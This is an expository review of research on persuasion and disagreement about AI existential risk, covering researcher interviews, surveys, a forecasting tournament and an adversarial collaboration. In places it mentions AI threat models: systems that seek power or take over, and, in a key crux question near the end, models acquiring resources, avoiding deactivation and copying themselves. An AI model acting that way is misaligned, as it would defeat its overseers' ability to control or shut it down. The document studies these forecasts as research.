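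Some researchers expected the normal course of AI development to solve the alignment problem. Others said that developers would test systems before release or wouldn't give them such a crude objective, that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. The most common replies about shutdown were that developers would design the objective differently and that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. In most of these objections, researchers grant that a badly chosen goal could cause trouble but deny that anyone would let such a system do much harm. So the disagreement is partly about how careful companies will be, and machine-learning researchers have less of an advantage over other people in judging that.

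In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates found that researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (rank correlation 0.37) and to have a higher h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work. But Gates examined many correlations without correcting for how many there were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) found that seniority made little difference in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI that matches human abilities, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations.

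### Did the interviews change anyone's mind?

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. Those are high figures for one conversation, but Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. Many of the 42 may have found the conversation interesting without becoming more worried, and some may have become more sceptical. About 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest, though the difference could be due to chance.

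These answers share the weaknesses of Wilson's pilot, which also relied on people's own reports of change. Here, the person asking the questions had also made the argument.

In some interviews, Gates asked people whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 who gave usable answers, 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. If none of the other 39 people changed their mind, the true share is 25%, not 41%. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (the correlation was 0.49), and Gates takes this as evidence that the answers are meaningful. They may be, but some people are also more willing than others to say that a conversation affected them.

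The transcripts record a few changes of view directly, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Nine of the 30 people who said that very general AI would never exist also estimated when it would. In the four of these cases that Gates checked, the person had said "never" first. An hour of discussion apparently changed some researchers' minds about the premise on timing, which matters because hardly anyone who rejected that premise was concerned about the risk.

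Stated interest was a poor predictor of action. Thirteen researchers said they might be interested in working on alignment, but none of them later reported doing anything new. Almost all of the 12 researchers who did report doing something new had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. This is consistent with the Harvard event, where newcomers' views changed most, but 12 people are too few to establish a pattern.

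### Which texts researchers liked

Gates also ran a pilot with Collin Burns in which 28 randomly selected machine-learning authors rated eight texts and talks introducing AI safety. They scored the pieces from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, received the highest overall ratings. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard came seventh, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power came last, although both were popular with people already concerned about the risk.

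Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Gates concluded that the field needed more short technical introductions written by machine-learning researchers for their peers. Like other message tests, the pilot measured appeal and not changes of belief, though the advice may be good for getting researchers to read something. A commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk, and that a text about something else could have won. Gates's own talk came second, which is another reason for caution.

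Field later used an excerpt from one of the same texts, Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in the randomised reading test with AI experts. Readers found it the most plausible of the four texts, but it produced no significant change in their beliefs. One reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Participants in the pilot had made similar complaints.

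### From research to outreach

The interviews and the pilot are now mainly historical evidence, because the researchers were discussing GPT-3. Someone who said in 2022 that very general AI was over 200 years away may well answer differently today.

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered machine-learning professionals one-on-one calls about AI safety. It spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, then announced that it was closing for lack of funding. According to its closing statement, only 52% gave feedback, which they did immediately after the call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41% of everyone who had a call. Some participants had applied because they were already interested, and Arkose had chosen others because it thought they were likely to benefit. A commenter asked whether Arkose had tracked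 participants' careers or published research, which would have been much better evidence.

### Familiarity and concern

Field asked whether experts who know the arguments are more worried. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that also funded the survey. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

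| Safety term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

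The experts who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. For example, 41% of those less familiar with the term "scalable oversight" agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The few safety researchers could have produced most of it. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, then with a plausible spread in everyone's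 answers, that alone would give a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among all the other experts.

Knowing a term is also different from knowing an argument. About half of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". The more concerned experts were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms, so a sceptic could equally use Field's reasoning to argue that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work.

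The much larger survey by Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern without relying on jargon. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median p(doom) of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. The odds at 9% are about 1.9 times the odds at 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the subject because they are concerned.

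Self-selection can't easily explain the 5%, though. The respondents who answered "very little" gave the same median as the whole sample, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that the example for this answer was "I can't remember thinking about this", and that the group also included people for whom the subject had come up in a few conversations. Many of them may have made up a number on the spot.

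### Why the worried may know more

A correlation like this can arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers put p(doom) at 15% and the other 80 put it at 4%. Half of the 20 go on to study the arguments, but only a tenth of the 80 do. The 18 who studied them then average about 10%, and the 82 who didn't average about 5%. Anyone who surveyed them afterwards might conclude that studying the arguments had doubled their estimates.

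People can also select themselves out, since someone who finds the first essay weak is unlikely to read five more. Those who end up knowing the subject well are then mostly people who were impressed by their early reading. In that case the arguments did persuade some people, but they would not necessarily persuade those who stopped.

A third possibility is that people get both their knowledge and their worry from their social circle. A student who joins an AI safety fellowship learns the vocabulary, makes friends who are worried and may come to depend on the field for a job. She might have become just as worried if her friends had never explained their reasons.

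The explanations make different predictions about researchers whom chance, and not their own interest, assigns to study the arguments.

| Why familiarity and concern go together | Researchers assigned to read alone | Researchers assigned to a group with worried colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments convince those who study them | Become more worried, even if they had no prior interest | Become more worried, by about as much as those who read alone |
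| Worried people choose to study them | Learn the terms but hardly change their estimates | Also hardly change |
| A social circle supplies both | Hardly change | Become more worried, and may become less so after leaving |

All three could be partly true. A good experiment would also assign some researchers the best sceptical work and follow up with anyone who gave up halfway.

Field's reading test is the closest to such an experiment. It is evidence against a brief text having a large effect on experts, but it can't rule out an effect of typical size. Comparing the groups' final answers would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, more than eight times the effect Coppock considers typical. Asking people the same questions before and after makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect that small. The reading also took under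 five minutes, whereas experts who know the subject well have presumably spent far longer on it. Specialists who spent months exchanging arguments with forecasters mostly kept their views, but they had chosen the subject long before.

The organisers of an AI safety course with more applicants than places could test the effect of longer exposure by admitting people by lottery and asking all applicants for their p(doom) before the course and a year later. The result would hold only for people interested enough to apply. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of spending time with people on the course, the organisers could send the reading list to a random half of those who didn't get in.

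## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants far more time with the arguments than a reading test or an interview allows. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence" between them.

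### Stages and rewards

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Some accounts swap the two numbers, but Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, reports in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate change. The other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

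Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris. First, participants made private forecasts. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, who discussed and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups could argue directly. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants wrote over five million words of explanation.

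To encourage good arguments, the institute paid cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. As in the message tests, the explanations with the most votes may not have been the most persuasive.

The institute also set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by stating what they really believe. A common example is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.21:

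0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If she says 50% or 90% instead, her expected penalty rises to 0.25.

### Scoring forecasts about 2100

This kind of reward doesn't work for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Few people care about a small bonus they might receive in 78 years, and nobody could collect it if humanity died out. The squared penalty also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% gets about 0.00001.

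Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for long-term questions are hard to find. One way around this is to score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, which researchers can check immediately.

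Participants in the tournament first estimated each long-run risk themselves, with no payment for accuracy. They then predicted what superforecasters and specialists would say, and the institute scored those predictions. Because they couldn't see the forecasts they would be scored against, they had to work out what well-informed people would conclude. If a participant expects a group to get close to the truth, her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about the group's answer.

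Karger and his collaborators tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. A third gave their forecasts unpaid, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

Superforecasters have a good record on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether they are accurate about 2100. Suppose a specialist puts the risk at 10% but expects superforecasters to say 0.5%. She does best by predicting 0.5%, which reflects her beliefs about superforecasters rather than AI. McCluskey worried that the method encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words. This is less of a problem for the headline results, because the institute mainly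 reports people's own estimates, where the specialist could still enter 10%. But those estimates were unpaid, so people had no direct financial incentive to make them accurate.

### The estimates for AI

Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Neither definition includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so both are narrower than most versions of p(doom).

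The table gives median estimates from the end of the tournament. The AI estimates come from AI specialists, the nuclear war estimates come from nuclear specialists, and the estimates for any cause come from all the specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Specialists' estimate divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
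| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |

The agreement on natural causes suggests specialists aren't simply gloomier about everything or worse at handling small numbers. Karger thinks asteroids are easier to agree about because there is a long record of how often they hit the Earth.

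In the discussions about AI, people who were more concerned expected faster progress, thought it would be harder to give AI systems human values, and expected companies to keep deploying powerful systems. The less concerned thought that progress would slow, that developers would solve the values problem, or that regulation would keep the riskiest systems out of use. Many also doubted that AI could kill nearly everyone, given how many people live in remote places. That objection can't explain much of the disagreement, since the two groups disagreed almost as much about the likelihood of a catastrophe that kills only a tenth of humanity.

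Specialists and superforecasters disagreed less about what AI would be able to do. Specialists expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. But specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about what happens once capable systems exist.

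### How far each side moved

Over the tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio fell by only about a third, from 12 to 8.

The gap narrowed only because the specialists lowered their estimates. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly, moving further from the specialists' view. Parallel persuasion would normally predict that each side moves toward the other, but it would predict a fall in both groups if most of what everyone read was sceptical. That may have been the case, since most of the people answering this question were superforecasters and only 27 were AI specialists.

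News could also have lowered both estimates. Karger suggests that specialists may have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention at the time. If news had reduced everyone's odds by a quarter, that would explain the superforecasters' entire decline but would lower the specialists' estimate only from 6% to about 4.6%, so something else would have to account for the rest of the specialists' decline.

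Dropouts are another possible cause. About half the specialists left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If five specialists gave estimates of 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median would be 6%. If the two most worried then left, the median would drop to 3% without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks most of the people who left would not have changed their estimates much anyway, but their leaving could still have shifted the median if their estimates differed from those of the people who stayed.

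The fall in the specialists' forecasts is statistically significant if one treats each forecast as independent, but Karger warns against relying on this. Teammates read the same comments, so if one persuasive person changes five others' minds, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. McCluskey adds that specialists in existential risk generally showed no clear tendency to move toward the middle.

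Individuals can also change their estimates without moving the median. McCluskey raised his own estimate of extinction from non-human causes from 0.01% to 2% after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count. One specialist who commented on his account recalled persuading "quite a few people" that the risks were greater by raising points they hadn't considered and correcting misreadings of the questions. Both cases fit the pattern at Harvard, where people changed their views most in response to arguments that were new to them.

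Citing an authority seems to have worked less well. Karger recalls specialists who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates various existential risks. A superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and they made no progress.

Agreement did not guarantee accuracy either. The specialists cut their median forecast for the 2030 computing cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' view. Persuasion probably made the specialists less accurate on this question, since by 2023 McCluskey had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single planned model from Anthropic.

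### Did people look for evidence that confirmed their views?

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider why four months of argument changed so little. They write that the result would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and felt freer to do so because decades would pass before any outcome could embarrass them.

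The participants' continued disagreement is puzzling for Bayesians only under conditions like those of Aumann's theorem, which assumes that people start with the same priors. These participants saw many of each other's estimates, but they had spent years in different professions and probably began with very different priors about how often new technologies lead to disaster. Even ideal reasoners in their place could have remained far apart.

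To support their explanation, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. These people also expected other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk to be higher than they were.

This pattern doesn't show that worried participants reasoned badly. People who seek confirmation might well forecast this way, but so would an honest forecaster who expects the danger to grow exponentially, because the early part of an exponential curve looks almost flat. Karger likewise told Rodriguez and Harris that it is very hard to distinguish a flat line from the start of an exponential curve.

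The choice of scale can also make one side look more extreme. If the middle view is 1%, a person who says 10% is nine percentage points away and a person who says 0.1% is less than one point away, although both differ from it by a factor of ten. The same applies to predictions of other people's views. If specialists say 3%, a sceptic who underestimates that figure can be wrong by at most three points, while a worried person who overestimates it can be wrong by twenty. A fair comparison would measure both sides' errors as ratios of odds.

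The overestimates are better evidence of bias, but they may arise simply because people often start from their own opinion when guessing what others think. Someone who puts the risk at 20% will then guess too high, and someone who puts it at 0.01% will guess too low.

Overall, superforecasters were better than the specialists at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many of them know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, which would help. The two groups did about equally well at predicting the specialists' forecasts. This suggests that the superforecasters understood the specialists' views about as well as the specialists themselves did, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters' own estimates were more accurate.

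The explanation also applies to sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million is equally safe from embarrassment, because if she is wrong, nobody will be left to point it out. The superforecasters moved slightly away from the specialists, as one might expect if they were looking for reasons to dismiss the danger, but the move could have had other causes. So the findings give some reason to suspect that people on both sides defended their existing views, and much less reason to think that the worried side did so more than the sceptics did.

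Researchers could test this by checking whether the most confident sceptics underestimated other people's forecasts by as large a factor as the most worried overestimated them. They could also compare how far people converged on short-run and long-run questions. If people fail to converge because feedback comes too late, they should converge more on the short-run questions. The tournament's data don't allow a reliable comparison, because too few people answered the short-run questions both early and late.

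### Objections from participants and readers

McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt he knew as much about AI risk as the specialists he met. He met only a small share of the participants, and the 32 AI specialists included published researchers from leading laboratories. But the organizers recruited partly through professional networks, blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

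This may have raised the specialists' estimates, but selection could also have lowered them. Karger says some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters declined because they didn't think the risks were serious, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked a broader question, so its median of 5% isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that estimates of a few percent aren't limited to people who would join a tournament like this one.

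Other participants complained that people lost interest. McCluskey thought that discussion produced very little after the first couple of weeks, although it went on for nearly three months. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and compared others to an argument between two ten-year-olds. Because people dropped out, superforecasters also greatly outnumbered everyone else on some questions. Thirty-three superforecasters, but only two AI specialists and five others, answered the question about the amount of computing used in the largest AI experiment. McCluskey suspects that this imbalance put mild social pressure on the specialists.

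The tournament also covered too much. McCluskey counts 59 questions, and the institute's total of 172 probably counts each date separately. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few points of real disagreement, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Karger agrees there should have been fewer questions and more structure in the debates.

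A reader raised a different concern, that the specialists' first median of 6% may have been influenced by the background material for the AI question, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. Superforecasters saw the same list, so it can't explain the whole gap, though they may have been better at ignoring it.

Later work could test some of these objections. If shallow discussion caused the disagreement, more time on a single subject should reduce it, and the institute's follow-up project had 22 people discuss only AI. To find out how much recruitment mattered, researchers would need to invite specialists at random from a defined group and keep most of them to the end. They could also give some participants the list of earlier estimates and others no numbers. The "1-in-X" format drastically lowered the public's estimates, but by 2024 the institute had not yet tested it on specialists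 or superforecasters.

### Which forecasts were accurate by 2025

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

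Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result that AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
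| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

By Bayes' rule, each result is evidence for the group that thought it more likely. On the Olympiad, the ratio of the two groups' probabilities is 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 in the specialists' favour. The four ratios multiply to about 65, but the results aren't independent, since the same advances in language models can raise every score. The combined evidence therefore favours the specialists' view of AI progress, but by much less than 65 to 1.

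On climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Specialists had also expected faster change in the AI cases, where it made them more accurate. This may be one reason why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

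Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur, so assuming little change usually worked. The 38 questions are therefore a poor test of who would foresee a sudden change.

### What short-run accuracy says about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

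Karger and his collaborators compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were very similar. The outcomes are therefore little evidence of which group is right about 2100, and they don't show that the two are equally likely to be right. A narrower test would compare people's estimates of AI risk with their accuracy on AI questions alone, because skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging AI.

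Proving the AI specialists right about AI progress would settle only part of the dispute. Superforecasters could accept that they had badly underestimated AI and consistently remain much less worried about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the world as profoundly, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from about 0.2% for extinction from AI without that assumption, and the specialists' was 6%, up from 2%. The questions with and without the assumption were worded slightly differently, but the specialists' estimate was still six times as high.

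More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%, so if he has, that will be fairly strong evidence for the specialists' view of progress. If he hasn't, that will favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

The same calculation applies to the extinction forecasts. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and specialists put it at 3%, so survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate (0.9962/0.97). Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible today should still find them almost equally credible if humanity survives to 2100.

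## Adversarial collaborations between sceptics and concerned specialists

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with a project on AI alone, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that both groups learned to state each other's case well. The groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred at the end.

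The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree restate each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to test four explanations of the dispute. The two sides might not have engaged with or understood each other. They might have different expectations of AI by 2030, or their expectations might differ only in the longer run. Or they might disagree about something more basic than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

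### Two months on one question

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended or approved them.

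Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which many people survive under permanent machine control would not necessarily count.

The sceptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. Moderators ran about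 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when discussion on the project's online forum became combative. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The programme favoured the case for concern, since Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching set of sceptical readings for the concerned group. If people simply move toward the views they read, the sceptics should have become much more worried.

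### How far the estimates moved

| Group | Median before | Median after | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 | 5 |

(The eleventh sceptic only corrected a typing error.)

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, or by 20%. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the odds counts as one step, the gap shrank from 8.4 steps to 7.7, or by only 8%. The same calculation for the earlier tournament gives 18%, so two months of concentrated discussion brought less convergence than the tournament's broader debate, although dropouts may have inflated the tournament's figure.

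Measured in percentage points, nearly all of the movement came from the concerned group, but in log-odds the sceptics' rise of 0.02 percentage points accounts for almost 40% of it.

Even these small changes are weak evidence about the effect of argument. In a group of 11 people, the median is the sixth-highest estimate, and one person accounts for the whole change on each side. The median concerned participant lowered their estimate from 25% to 20% because people had been taking the risk more seriously than expected.

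The project ran just after GPT-4 came out, when regulators and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited policy responses to AI, and their changes made up about 70% of the group's total fall. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely. Another said the change came from thinking harder about regulation, and the project itself may have prompted that thinking.

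Of the other three, one had found evidence that humans were less to blame for the extinction of related species than that person had previously thought. Another went from 65% to 55% after the discussions made it seem more likely that AI would take over without people immediately dying out. The definition left out that outcome, so this person had moved some probability to it without becoming much more hopeful. The third gave no reason.

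Some sceptics did respond to points that were new to them. One raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering the dangers of a period in which AI systems gain control over people but are not yet clearly superior to them. Another raised theirs after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died much later, but they later reversed part of the increase. A third had previously cut their forecast, then doubled it because most other people's were higher.

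### Whether each side understood the other

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants gave all three when summarising the sceptics' case. The sceptics summarised the other side about as well, mentioning the difficulty of giving AI human values, the speed of recent progress, and companies' incentives to be careless.

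Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the sceptics' own arguments into six themes. Two of these, which turned out to be central to the dispute, are missing from the themes they found in the concerned group's summaries. One is that there is little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. The other is that 2100 is too soon for dangerous systems, even if they appear eventually.

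Rosenberg and colleagues also judged the summaries themselves. In a stricter test, independent judges would try to tell the summaries from statements by real supporters of each view. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them or had its facts wrong, although most were satisfied with the other group (seven of the sceptics and six of the concerned). The report calls its evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. Still, simple ignorance of the other side's case seems unlikely to have kept the two groups so far apart.

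### Cruxes and the value of information

During a call, one sceptic noticed that their forecast was inconsistent. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. But a forecaster who expects to be more worried later, on average, should already be more worried now. The sceptic therefore multiplied the estimate by ten, although it remained tiny.

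The project's search for cruxes follows the same principle. A crux is a question, usually resolving by 2030, whose answer would change someone's p(doom). Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of most of these questions and about an hour on each of four others. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's p(doom) would have to be if the event did not happen.

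Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person with a p(doom) of 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening and would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 29.7%, because the two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

To measure how informative a crux is, the project used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score below 0. At 25%, the woman in the example expects a score of −0.562 (using natural logarithms). If she could learn the answer to the crux first, she would expect −0.533. An oracle who told her whether AI will cause a catastrophe would bring her to 0. The crux therefore gives her about 5% of what the oracle would:

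(0.562 − 0.533) / 0.562 ≈ 5%

The improvement in her expected score is the crux's *value of information*. This example is typical of the best cruxes the project found. Rosenberg and colleagues picked out each person's most informative question, and the median such question achieved 5.3% of the maximum value of information in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

Many questions had no value by this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page with the project's anonymised data and code, gives the example of a participant whose p(doom) would stay at 3% whether or not AI came to play a large part in serious cyberattacks. For the median person in each group, it also made no difference whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

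An alarming event can also have little value as a crux if people consider it very unlikely. The median sceptic's p(doom) would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first, but the sceptics gave this only about a 0.25% chance. Someone whose p(doom) is very low can't consistently expect it to change much. If it is 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to it reaching 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

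### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

A crux can change both people's minds without bringing them closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question would narrow or widen the disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can acquire resources effectively, avoid deactivation "in the wild", and plan how to copy themselves without human help. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the pairs, counting two slightly different versions of the question together.

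The table shows the answers of the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the names the project gave them.

| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | p(doom) now | p(doom) if they do | p(doom) if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If evaluators find the abilities, both people become more worried, but Yael moves much further in percentage points and the gap grows. It narrows only if they don't, because Yael is then somewhat reassured. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's forecasts into a 22.2% chance that evaluators find the abilities, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points:

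0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

That is about one point less than today, or roughly 5%. The report's own logarithmic measure gives 5.35%.

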